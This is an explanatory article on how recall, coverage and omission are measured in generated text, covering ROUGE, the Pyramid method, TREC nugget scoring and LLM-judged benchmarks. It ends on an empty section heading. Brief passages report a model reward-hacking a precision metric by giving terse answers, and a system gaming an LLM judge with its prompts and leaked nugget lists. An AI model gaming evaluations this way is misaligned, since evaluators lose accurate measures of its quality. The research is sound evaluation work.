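# Measuring what generated text leaves out: recall, coverage and detail benchmarks

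## What an omission is and how a score for it is built

A summary, translation, image caption or answer written by a computer program can have two kinds of error. A commission error is content that is wrong or invented, which people who work on language models usually call a hallucination. An omission is content that the text should have included but did not. To measure omissions, an evaluator first creates an answer key that records what a complete text should contain. The evaluator then divides the key into countable pieces, called content units, and calculates the share of them that the text conveys. This share is the text's recall, or coverage.

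Commission errors are easier to count than omissions because a reader can check a false sentence by itself. With a reliable history of a bridge, a reader can check the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" without reading the rest of the text. An omission leaves no sentence to check, and whether anything is missing depends on an earlier decision about what belonged in the text. Few readers would call an article on the bridge incomplete because it never gives the weight of the rivets. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to settle on one definite set of facts that an answer should contain, so they measure each answer against a chosen collection of texts.

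Omissions also tend to survive review. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted extra entries and gaps in lists of acceptable answers, then asked language models to review them. The models caught the extra entries six to seven times as often as the gaps. They also reported errors in flawless lists, so some of their catches were luck. After subtracting this false-alarm rate, the detection rate on one set of word lists was 30 percentage points for extra entries and 9 for gaps, and the confidence interval for gaps included zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can challenge an extra entry because it is written down, but must redo the author's work to find a gap. They tested only one review procedure, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reports much the same weakness.

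### Tasks that keep everything and tasks that select

For some tasks, omission can be defined exactly using logic. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) starts from a proposal by Dušek and Kasner for programs that turn structured data into sentences. Suppose the input records that a place, x, is a restaurant, serves Italian food and has low prices. The sentence "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" matches the input because each follows from the other. "x is an Italian restaurant" also follows from the input, but it omits the low prices, which can't be inferred from it. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" has the opposite fault, because the input contains nothing about vegetarian food. "x is a veggie restaurant" has both faults.

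The logical test shows whether information is missing but not how much, which is one reason to count units. As van Deemter points out, the test applies in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. Slot-to-text generation is such a task (a slot is a labelled field, such as price or cuisine, with a value to put into words), and translation comes close. A summary must also follow from its source, but the source need not follow from the summary, because a summary should keep only the most important content. Reiter goes further in *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post of February 2026, arguing that adding unimportant data can make a text less useful. Leaving a trivial fact out of a summary is therefore not an error, and an answer key for summaries has to include somebody's judgment of what matters.

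That judgment depends on what readers will infer. In Van Deemter's example, a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, so listeners conclude that none is coming. If one arrives, the forecast has misinformed them, even though every sentence in it was true. Open-ended writing is even harder to judge, because there is no defined input to compare the text with. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always determine objectively whether a political essay is informative enough.

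### Precision, recall and the F score

Suppose that an answer key has 10 facts. A system's output contains 8 statements, and 6 of them match a fact in the key, one fact each. Four facts are missing from the output, and two statements have no counterpart in the key. Recall is the share of the key that the output conveys. Precision is the share of the output's statements that are correct or supported, here by the key. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

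- recall = 6 / 10 = 0.60
- precision = 6 / 8 = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients. An output with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. Evaluators who care more about one side use F-beta, which has a setting for the balance:

- F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

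With β = 1 this is F1. Values above 1 favour recall, so with β = 2 the example's score drops to about 0.63. With β = 0.5, which favours precision, it rises to 0.71.

The two unmatched statements may be false, or they may be true but absent from the key. An evaluator who checks statements against web search results would find a precision of 1.00 if both are true, while one who checks against the key finds 0.75 either way. Precision scored against an incomplete key can therefore be misleading. Chen and colleagues asked models of increasing size to list the words for a given meaning and scored the lists against WordNet, a lexical database. From the smallest model to the largest, recall rose from 0.23 to 0.58 while precision fell from 0.15 to 0.13. They treat that precision as a lower bound because WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, and a larger model that lists one of them loses precision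 for it.

### Five choices behind every score

The score is easy to calculate once the counts exist. Producing the counts requires five decisions: where the answer key comes from, how finely to divide it into content units, what qualifies as a match, how much weight each unit gets, and how much to penalize extra text.

An answer key can come from the input data, experts, reference texts or another model, and any gaps in it affect the score. Dejl and colleagues build their key from background texts, keeping only the facts that a model rates as relevant to the question. A fact missing from those texts can't be counted as an omission, and if the texts contain misinformation, an answer loses points for rightly leaving it out. In one deployment with 43,227 scored items, Chen and colleagues found that gaps outnumbered false entries in model-written keys by about ten to one, although a model also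 judged what counted as an error.

Some evaluators measure recall without a key. They choose a number K, divide the number of supported facts in the output by K, and cap the score at 1. If all 8 statements in the example are true and K is 10, recall is 0.80, whichever facts the output left out. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* to compare five ways of training models to be more factual. They set K to the typical number of claims in an earlier batch of answers, which was 20 for one set of prompts and 19 for another. They found that the choice of K affected the results more than any of the five methods did, as did the choice of evidence source and the choice of judge.

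How finely the key is divided into facts can change a score a good deal. Dejl and colleagues split "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" into two claims; a coarser scheme would count one. If the four missing facts in the 10-fact key had been written as one long fact, the same output would have a recall of 6/7, or 0.86, instead of 0.6. When Dejl and colleagues measured the answers of the open model gpt-oss-120b with two of their own metrics, it averaged 0.71 on one and 0.83 on the other. They think the likely cause is that the stricter metric splits the background texts into more and smaller pieces. A coverage score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which metric produced it.

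Matching decides which units the output gets credit for. The evaluator may require identical wording, ask a person, or use a language model as the judge. Each method has to settle whether "affordable" conveys a low price and whether "the early 1930s" is close enough to 1931. A judge that is too strict counts units as missing when the output contains them. If it rejects one of the six matches in the example, recall falls to 0.50 and precision to 0.63. Dejl and colleagues saw this problem in their simplest metric, where a model reads everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts. The model sometimes failed to match a fact with its equivalent in the answer when the wording differed.

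Plain recall weighs every unit equally, which is reasonable for a restaurant listing but doubtful for a medical record. If two of the four missing facts in the example count three times as much as the others, the key totals 14 points, the output gets 6, and recall drops from 0.60 to 0.43. Weights make the score better reflect what a reader loses, but choosing them adds another subjective judgment.

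Finally, a score may penalize extra text. Recall alone does not, so adding material can raise it but never lower it. Precision penalizes unsupported statements, and a length limit caps the number of words. True but irrelevant statements can still pass a precision check, because several widely used factuality metrics give credit for any claim that the evidence supports. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out claims unrelated to the prompt, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

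Any such score captures only part of the quality it stands in for, and a model trained to raise the score may do so without improving that quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this failure formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they rewarded factual precision alone. Their model learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers, because an answer consisting of one correct fact already earns a perfect score.

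### Omissions in medical advice and in the research literature

The best-known evidence that omissions do harm comes from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases, covering ten specialties, in which a primary care physician had sent a question to a specialist. Each case has a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, with 4,249 across all the cases. Three physicians rated every action for appropriateness and for the harm at stake. The study counted failing to recommend an appropriate action as an error of omission and recommending an inappropriate one as an error of commission.

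Omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severely harmful errors, which is the figure people quote, and 50.2% of their harmful errors across all severities. A reference program that chose actions at random had a share of 63.9% among its severe errors, so a large part of the 76.6% reflects how many actions on the menu were dangerous to leave out. The models still exceeded that baseline by about 13 points. Another reference program, which offered only reassurance, made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, roughly twice as many as the best models.

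In a 2026 revision of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues report that their grading model often recorded an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. They call the grader very strict, though its verdicts matched those of physicians about as well as physicians matched one another. The revision weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24, and gives half credit for a partly correct recommendation. It covers newer models, and omissions still account for most of the potential for harm.

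A second medical benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), had similar results. It scored six models separately for harm by omission and harm by commission. The models' average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while their average commission harm was at most 0.61. A Claude Opus model assigned the scores, and Opus was also one of the six models tested, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that omission harm was higher.

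Research has paid much more attention to hallucination than to omission. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a leading conference on computational linguistics, and found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". For EMNLP 2025, another large conference in the field, the counts were 64 and 1. In an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. Reiter describes the ACL count as a quick search, and it missed at least one paper: *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025), presented at ACL that year, uses "omission" in its abstract for models that skip parts of a request. A handful of such papers would barely change the imbalance. Reiter suspects that omission's neglect is connected to its difficulty, since many researchers prefer problems that the field already understands fairly well, and there is less agreement on how to detect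 an omission than on how to detect a hallucination.

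## Word overlap and content units in news summaries: ROUGE and the Pyramid method

In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a yearly event where research groups tested their summarization programs on the same news articles. For the first few years, assessors scored content by hand, as Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown explain in *The Pyramid Method* (2007). Software split one human-written summary into pieces, ranging from a noun phrase to a long sentence. An assessor then rated from 1 to 5 how fully the program's summary expressed each piece. The summary's coverage was the average of these ratings, which amounts to recall with partial credit.

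Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimates that a manual evaluation on DUC's scale takes more than 3,000 hours of labour. Each summary was scored against a single reference, and an analysis of the 2001 conference found that the choice of reference affected a score more than the choice of program did. Some programs lost points for including highly relevant content that the reference lacked.

### ROUGE

Lin tackled the cost with ROUGE, a software package that compares words automatically. Its basic measure, ROUGE-N, uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

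- ROUGE-N = Σ Count_match(n-gram) / Σ Count(n-gram)

Both sums run over the n-grams of the reference summary. Count is how many times an n-gram occurs in the reference, and Count_match is how many of those occurrences the new summary matches. The denominator depends only on the reference, so ROUGE-N is a recall measure whose content units are strings of words. With several references, Lin scores the summary against each one and keeps the highest score. The organizers of DUC 2004 used four references for each program's output, according to the slides of *An Introduction to DUC-2004*.

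Suppose the reference is "the storm that hit the coast on Sunday killed six people", which has 11 words and 10 two-word sequences. Two candidate summaries score as follows:

- "six died when a storm struck coastal areas Sunday": ROUGE-1 = 3/11 = 0.27 and ROUGE-2 = 0/10 = 0
- "the storm that hit the coast on Sunday": ROUGE-1 = 8/11 = 0.73 and ROUGE-2 = 7/10 = 0.70

The first candidate conveys everything in the reference but shares only three words with it. The second scores far higher, even though it is a copied fragment that omits the deaths.

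ROUGE-2 can also give the same score to two sentences whose word order gives them opposite meanings. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only one word pair with the reference, "the gunman". ROUGE-L, another measure in the package, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It gives the first sentence 3/4 and the second 2/4. ROUGE-L can combine precision and recall, but for DUC Lin set β, the weight on recall, so high that only recall counted.

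Despite these faults, ROUGE often ranked programs much as the assessors did. Lin calculated the correlation between programs' average ROUGE and coverage scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. For 100-word summaries of single articles, ROUGE-2 reached 0.99 on the 2002 data and 0.84 on the 2001 data with one reference. Correlations were generally lower for summaries of several articles. On the 2003 data, ROUGE-2 reached 0.69 with one reference and 0.79 with four. ROUGE-1 reached only 0.48 on the 2001 data, but rose to 0.86 when Lin excluded very common words such as "the".

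All of these figures compare averages over about 30 to 300 summaries per program. A few paraphrases that ROUGE fails to match have little effect on such an average, so a high correlation is weak evidence that ROUGE can detect an omission in a single summary.

### How the Pyramid method counts and weighs content

Nenkova and Passonneau published the Pyramid method in 2004, the same year as ROUGE. They started from the fact that people asked to summarize the same articles choose different content. The method treats this disagreement as information about importance, since a fact that every writer includes probably matters more than one that a single writer includes. It has four steps:

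1. Several people each write a summary of the same articles.
2. Annotators look for information that appears in more than one of the summaries, in whatever words, and make each such piece a content unit. They split whatever appears in only one summary into clauses and make each clause a unit.
3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it.
4. Annotators mark the units that a new summary expresses, add up their weights, and divide by the best total that a summary could have reached.

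In an example from Nenkova and colleagues, six people summarized the news about an industrial espionage case. All six wrote that an executive named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, though one called it a hiring and another a recruitment, so that content unit has a weight of 6. Three gave the date, March 1993, which has a weight of 3. Most sets of articles yield a few units that everyone mentions and many that only one person mentions, hence the name "pyramid". Evaluators of question answering used similar units at the time, called nuggets, but took them mostly from the systems' own answers, so a nugget's frequency did not indicate its importance.

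Suppose that four people summarize several articles about the storm, and that annotators find seven units:

| Content unit | Reference summaries containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The storm killed six people | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| It hit the coast on Sunday | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Power failed across the region | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Schools closed | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Soldiers joined the rescue | 3, 4 | 2 |
| A ferry ran aground | 2 | 1 |
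| Insurers expect heavy claims | 4 | 1 |

A new summary mentions only the deaths and the Sunday landfall, for a total weight of 4 + 3 = 7. The original pyramid score divides this by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. No two units have a combined weight above 7, so the score is 7/7 = 1.00. The modified score instead uses the average number of units in the human summaries, which is four. The best four weigh 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, so the score is 7/12 = 0.58. The original score behaves like precision because it measures only whether the chosen content was the most important available, while the modified score behaves like recall and is lower here because the summary omits content such as the power failure.

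The two scores also treat extra material differently. A longer summary might contain the first four units in the table plus three facts that none of the four people mentioned. The seven highest-weighted units total 16, so its original score is 12/16 = 0.75. Its modified score is 12/12 = 1.00, because the three extra facts don't increase the denominator.

Nenkova and colleagues preferred the modified score in practice. It distinguished better between programs and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes. It also took less work, because annotators didn't have to divide content outside the pyramid into units.

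### Agreement, references and cost

At DUC 2005, two NIST judges separately rated how well each summary responded to a stated request for information. Nenkova and colleagues compared these ratings with the other scores for 25 programs on 20 sets of articles:

| Score | Correlation with judge 1 | Correlation with judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pyramid score | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Modified pyramid score | 0.81 | 0.90 |
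| ROUGE-2 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The correlation between the two judges was 0.83. ROUGE-2 agreed with the first judge more closely than either pyramid score did, and with the second judge about as closely. Hand annotation therefore had no clear advantage over counting word pairs for ranking programs. But a pyramid score comes with a list of the important units that a summary left out, which ROUGE can't provide.

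To find out how many reference summaries the method needs, Nenkova and colleagues collected ten for each of three sets of articles and scored some of them against pyramids built from the others. With a single reference, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 depending on which reference was used. They treated score differences below 0.06 as meaningless and counted how often a smaller pyramid gave a different verdict on a pair of summaries than one built from nine references. This happened 35% of the time with one reference, 14% with four and 10% with five. With one reference, 8% of the verdicts on pairs that truly differed ranked the worse summary higher; with four, this almost never happened. They concluded that four or five references were enough.

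Teufel and van Halteren, who analysed summaries in a similar way, had estimated that a stable ranking needs 20 to 30 reference summaries. Nenkova and colleagues attribute their higher estimate to a stricter test, which counted every change in rank, however small the difference in score. Van Halteren and Teufel also collected 50 summaries of one text and found that new content kept appearing as they added summaries, with no sign of levelling off. This result may matter more for measuring omissions, because it means that a handful of references can give a stable ranking while still missing much of the content a summary could include.

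Even four references per topic were expensive. For 2005, NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* sets out a plan, subject to funding, for four references on each of 30 topics and ten on each of 20, a total of 320 summaries. A team at Columbia University then built 20 pyramids, and 26 annotators scored 27 summaries against each one. Two people independently annotated each of six sets, and had to check every 250-word summary for between 88 and 171 units. Their agreement on which units were present ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores differed by about 0.06 on average, the same as the smallest difference that Nenkova and colleagues considered meaningful.

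### Length caps and what happened without them

DUC's length caps kept programs from raising recall by copying more of the article. In 2004 NIST cut off every summary at the target length and gave no bonus for a shorter one. The 2005 rules were the same, with a limit of 250 words. When every program has the same space, each minor fact takes up room that a major one could have used, so recall alone is a reasonable basis for comparison.

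From about 2015, researchers building summarizers with neural networks stopped setting a fixed length for summaries. Most of them switched from ROUGE recall to ROUGE F1, expecting its precision component to penalize long summaries. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) tested that expectation on a standard collection of news articles in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*. They had three simple programs produce summaries of 50 to 300 words, and a neural model produce shorter ones of varying length. Recall rose with length throughout, even for a program that picked sentences at random. F1 rose steeply up to about 100 words, then declined slowly.

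The 16 re-examined systems wrote summaries that averaged 43 to 85 words, a range in which F1 still rewards length. Randomly chosen sentences scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85, a gain of about five points from length alone. A difference of that size could decide which of two published systems looked better.

Sun and colleagues proposed dividing a system's F1 by the F1 of random sentences of the same total length, which reversed some earlier conclusions. For example, compressing the sentences that one system extracted from articles roughly halved the summary length, from 82 words to 43, and lowered F1 from 0.409 to 0.362. After the correction, the compressed version scored higher, at 1.47 times the random score compared with 1.38 for the uncompressed version.

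Human ratings also rose with length. In a small trial with six systems, the correlation between average length and rated informativeness was 0.96. When Sun and colleagues showed people longer and longer openings of the same articles, the informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. A longer extract does leave out less, but this means the rating can't distinguish a system that chooses content well from one that just writes more.

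### Automated content units

Researchers have since mostly tried to remove the human labour from the Pyramid method. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) trace the main steps in *SCURank*. In 2019, Shapira and colleagues had crowd workers write down content units directly, without merging or weighting them. In 2021, Zhang and Bansal extracted units with software that identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. In 2024, Nawrath and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the units, and found the units to be of high quality.

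Wang and colleagues replace the human summaries too. They use language models to write nine summaries of an article, extract the units from each, and group units with the same meaning. A unit's weight is the size of its group. They score each summary by dividing the sum of its weights by the square root of its length, then use the ranking to train a smaller summarizer. This only partly corrects for length, since a summary that doubles in length while keeping the same density of equally common units still gains about 41%. Because models write the summaries, the weights now measure what models tend to mention, and an important fact that all nine summaries leave out has no weight. The gain from the method was modest, and part of the evidence for it was ROUGE itself. On one test set, the trained model's ROUGE-1 score was 44.8, compared with 43.8 without any ranking.

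The old hand annotations are still useful. *PreSumm* (2025), a study on predicting how well systems will summarize a document before they try, tested its predictions against Pyramid scores from DUC and its successor, the Text Analysis Conference. These scores cover about 50 systems a year and were the only human evaluations the researchers could find that didn't overlap with their training data.

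Many developers now skip content units and ask a language model to grade the whole summary. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with unit counting on summaries of 445 contracts by eight models from 2024 and 2025. The judge's scores for avoiding hallucination were nearly identical across the eight models. Its completeness scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, while the share of extracted facts that the summaries covered ranged from 0.06 to 0.20. The two measures agreed on the most and least complete models, so the case for counting units is weaker for completeness than for hallucination. The low coverage is not alarming, because the facts were extracted from the full contract, including minor details.

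To allow for this, Fahimi and colleagues label each fact in the source as a main point or a supporting detail. Their preservation score multiplies the share of main points kept by the share of supporting details left out. In one example, a summary with two of four main points and one of three details scores 2/4 × 2/3 = 0.33. A summary with three main points and two details scores lower, at 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25, although it omits less. Fahimi and colleagues have not yet compared the score with human preferences. On a second dataset, of screenshots, summaries written by people scored 0.40, lower than those from seven of the eight models.

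When Fahimi and colleagues had five models summarize groups of documents in under 100 words, the judge's hallucination scores fell from nearly 10 out of 10, where 10 means no hallucination, to between 3.6 and 7.0. They read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the scores were low mainly because the judge was comparing each summary with a reference several times as long. It often treated details dropped for brevity as unsupported claims. The model with the best overall grade in this test often ignored the 100-word limit, though the data can't establish that the extra words raised its grade.

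## Counting nuggets in answers: the TREC evaluations

NIST also runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared tasks. Its question-answering track began in 1999 with questions that have one short answer, such as how many calories are in a Big Mac. In 2003 the track added definition questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", as Voorhees explains in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. A good response to a definition question combines facts from several documents. NIST's assessors listed the relevant facts, called nuggets, for each question and checked every response against the list.

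### Vital nuggets, okay nuggets and the character allowance

An assessor compiles the list from all the systems' responses to a question and from the assessor's own searches. Each nugget must be small enough that the assessor can decide yes or no whether a response contains it. The assessor then marks some nuggets as "vital", meaning a response can't be good without them. The others are "okay", meaning worth including but not required. Finally, the assessor marks which nuggets each response conveys, regardless of wording. A single assessor decides which nuggets matter, whereas the Pyramid method in effect lets several writers vote.

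In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes a pilot of the method with 25 questions. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?" an assessor listed six nuggets. The three vital ones were his acting, his accident and his treatment. The okay nuggets included his campaigning on spinal cord injuries and his autobiography. One system's response mentioned the acting, the accident and the campaigning. Only vital nuggets count toward recall, so its recall was 2/3.

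Precision was harder, because nobody could say how many facts a response contained. In a trial before the pilot, assessors found it unworkable to count them. Voorhees gives the example of a text fragment saying that Reeve "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake" of *Rear Window*, which could be one fact or four. Recall alone would have given a perfect score to a system that returned the entire document collection, so she used length as a rough substitute for precision. Each nugget returned, vital or okay, earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, and a response loses precision only if it is longer than its total allowance:

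- recall = vital nuggets returned / vital nuggets on the list
- allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets returned + okay nuggets returned)
- precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance; otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length

Suppose a list has 5 vital nuggets, and an 800-character response contains 3 of them plus 2 okay ones. Recall is 3/5 = 0.60. The allowance is 500 characters, so precision is 1 − 300/800 = 0.625. The final score is F-beta, where β was 5 in the pilot and in 2003, and 3 from 2004. With β = 3, the score is 10 × 0.625 × 0.60 / (9 × 0.625 + 0.60), or about 0.60.

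The choice of β hardly affects this response because its precision and recall are nearly equal. It matters a great deal if the system adds 1,200 characters and picks up one more vital nugget:

| | 800 characters | 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Vital nuggets returned | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Okay nuggets returned | 2 | 2 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| F with β = 1 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
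| F with β = 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| F with β = 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Voorhees called the value of 5 arbitrary, but she chose a high number because the assessors cared most about content and because length is a crude measure of precision. In the pilot, the scores matched the assessors' overall impressions. The two systems whose answers they liked best came first and second, and the two they liked least came last. When a second assessor made a separate nugget list for each question, the only change in the ranking of the eight entries was that two nearly tied ones swapped places.

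### A baseline that copied sentences

*TREC2003 QA at BBN* (Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel) describes a baseline that a team at the research company BBN Technologies gave NIST in 2003 to score alongside the official entries, so that every group could see what its own methods added. The program searched for the person or thing in the question and copied each sentence that mentioned it from the top 1,000 documents. It skipped a sentence if more than 70% of its words had already appeared, and stopped at about 4,000 characters.

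The baseline scored 0.49, while the median score that year was 0.192. Only BBN's own three entries beat the baseline, at 0.520, 0.521 and 0.555. Xu and colleagues suggested that either the field was immature or long answers had "fooled" the measure, which used a β of 5. Their error analysis supports the second explanation. Perfect precision on every question would have raised their best entry's score only from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797.

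Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*, tested the effect of β. Their system at MIT had scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters, while BBN's best entry averaged 2,059. With β = 1, the two systems were virtually tied and the MIT system was well ahead of the baseline. They didn't conclude that 1 was the correct value, arguing that a student writing a term paper would want high recall and someone reading on a small handheld device would want the opposite.

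NIST lowered β to 3 for 2004. The baseline's high rank may have prompted the change, though Voorhees had never argued strongly for the original value. The lower setting reduces the reward for length but does not remove it (see table).

### Errors and gaps in the assessors' lists

MIT submitted the same answers three times in 2003 and scored 0.309, 0.282 and 0.282. On "Who is Alger Hiss?" one copy scored 0.671 and the other two scored zero. Hildebrandt and colleagues counted 48 cases across the three copies where an assessor had overlooked a nugget that was clearly present. Voorhees's 2004 overview reports that with 50 questions, two scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real. Few of the 2003 entries differed by that much, and BBN's best system didn't beat its own baseline by that much either. NIST used 65 targets in 2004, partly to reduce this error.

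The distinction between vital and okay nuggets was also open to dispute. Hildebrandt and colleagues disagreed with an assessor who, for the company Bausch & Lomb, marked the number of employees and number of countries as vital but the location of the headquarters as only okay. They also pointed out that a response with every okay nugget and no vital ones scores zero, although it would be somewhat useful to a reader.

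The lists also had gaps, a more serious problem for measuring omissions. The MIT system returned the fact that the skier Alberto Tomba is Italian, but no nugget covered it. The 2003 lists drew on the participants' responses, so a fact that every system missed could be absent from the list, and then no system lost points for omitting it.

A small experiment in 2005 suggests how much people differ on what belongs in an answer. A person at the University of Maryland wrote down what he considered good nuggets for each question, and NIST scored his answers alongside the systems' entries. Voorhees and Dang report in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* that he scored 0.299, compared with 0.248 for the best system. His recall was only 0.296, meaning that his answers conveyed less than a third of what the assessors considered vital. A system could score higher than he did, because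 he sometimes repeated information that the rules excluded and his answers were short.

### AutoNuggetizer

TREC revived the method in 2024 for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. The questions came from the logs of the Bing search engine, the collection held 113 million passages, and answers could be up to 400 words long. There were 301 questions. Writing a nugget list by hand took an assessor about two and a half hours per question, so Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had a language model do the work. Their program, AutoNuggetizer, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in three steps:

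1. The model reads the documents that are relevant to the question and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long. A separate model-based tool, UMBRELA, decides which documents are relevant.
2. The model labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.
3. The model reads an answer and marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

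The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, with no credit for partial support. The character allowance and the F score are gone, so the 400-word limit is the only restraint on padding.

One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. The program's list included these four vital nuggets, which it checked against a sample answer:

| Vital nugget | Result |
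|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Supported |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Supported |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Partly supported |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Not supported |

On these four alone, the answer would score 0.50. It gets no credit for mentioning that the rulers received economic benefits in exchange for slaves.

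To check the program, NIST assessors judged 45 entries on 56 questions. For 36 questions, they edited a list of nuggets the model had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch. In both cases, they matched nuggets to answers by hand. Pradeep and colleagues then compared the human and automatic rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

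When each system's scores were averaged over all the questions, tau was 0.887 for the edited lists and 0.727 for the handwritten ones. Ignoring ties, the program put about 94% and 86% of system pairs, respectively, in the same order as the assessors. Part of the gap comes from the handwritten lists covering fewer questions, since tau fell to 0.826 with only 20 of the edited lists. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), an early analysis of 21 questions, had reported a tau of 0.783.

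Rankings on a single question agreed much less. The average tau per question was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the lists and the scoring rule, so the program and the assessors ordered roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs of systems differently. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the program can rank systems but is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. Much of the disagreement comes from the lists. When the model only matched answers against lists that people had edited, the average tau per question rose from 0.49 to 0.66.

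GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors when matching nuggets to answers. With the edited lists, it marked 27% of nuggets as supported and 19% as partly supported, compared with 36% and 7% for the assessors. A different model or prompt might give other results. Pradeep and colleagues also had only one assessor's decisions for each answer, so they couldn't tell whether the model disagreed with people more than people disagree with one another.

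Evaluators have since adapted the three-way marking. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for search systems that ask users to clarify their questions, gives each nugget a weight and has a judge mark it as fully, partly or not covered. An answer that contradicts a nugget gets the same mark as one that never mentions it.

### Systems that know the nuggets in advance

If a model can write a nugget list, a system under test can write a similar one and build its answer around it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system could gain this way on 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC task on news in Chinese, Russian and Persian. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for each request, as questions with answers, without help from a language model. The judge was Auto-ARGUE, a program that uses the open model Llama 3.3 70B to check whether each sentence of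 a report contains nuggets and whether the cited source supports it.

Dietz and colleagues built a system called Crucible that writes its own nuggets, searches for documents, extracts sentences that address each nugget, and assembles them into a report with citations. They then gave it two kinds of inside information, separately and together:

- **The judge's prompts.** Crucible ran the judge's own checks on its sentences and dropped those that failed. The share of citations that supported their sentences rose by 18% to 20%. Nugget recall generally fell, because the filter only removes text.
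- **The assessors' nuggets.** Crucible used the real list in place of its own. Nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%.

With both kinds of information, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget recall, citation support and the two other measures. Dietz and colleagues don't regard this as real progress. When they compared an ordinary report with one that used both kinds of information, they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, although one of them found the second report's citations more trustworthy. The comparison covered only one request and the researchers judged it themselves, so it is weak evidence about quality. The scores are much stronger evidence that a system can achieve high recall by knowing the nugget list.

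Even if the assessors' list never leaks, a system can come up with some of the same questions. For a request about lawsuits against Bayer, Crucible independently produced one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered the company to pay a plaintiff. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when a model drafts the list and people only edit it, as in the AutoNuggetizer evaluation.

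Agreement with human judges can also weaken once systems copy an evaluator's methods. Dietz and colleagues cite an experiment by Clarke and Dietz on UMBRELA, the tool that selects documents for AutoNuggetizer. For ordinary systems, UMBRELA's rankings had a tau of 0.89 with human rankings. After systems began using UMBRELA's judgments to reorder their search results, tau fell to 0.63, and to 0.38 among the top ten. Human assessors did judge the reordered results to be better, but UMBRELA had become poor at ranking the best systems. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping nuggets and prompts secret and running evaluations on platforms where developers can't see them.

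### Nuggets lost in the search

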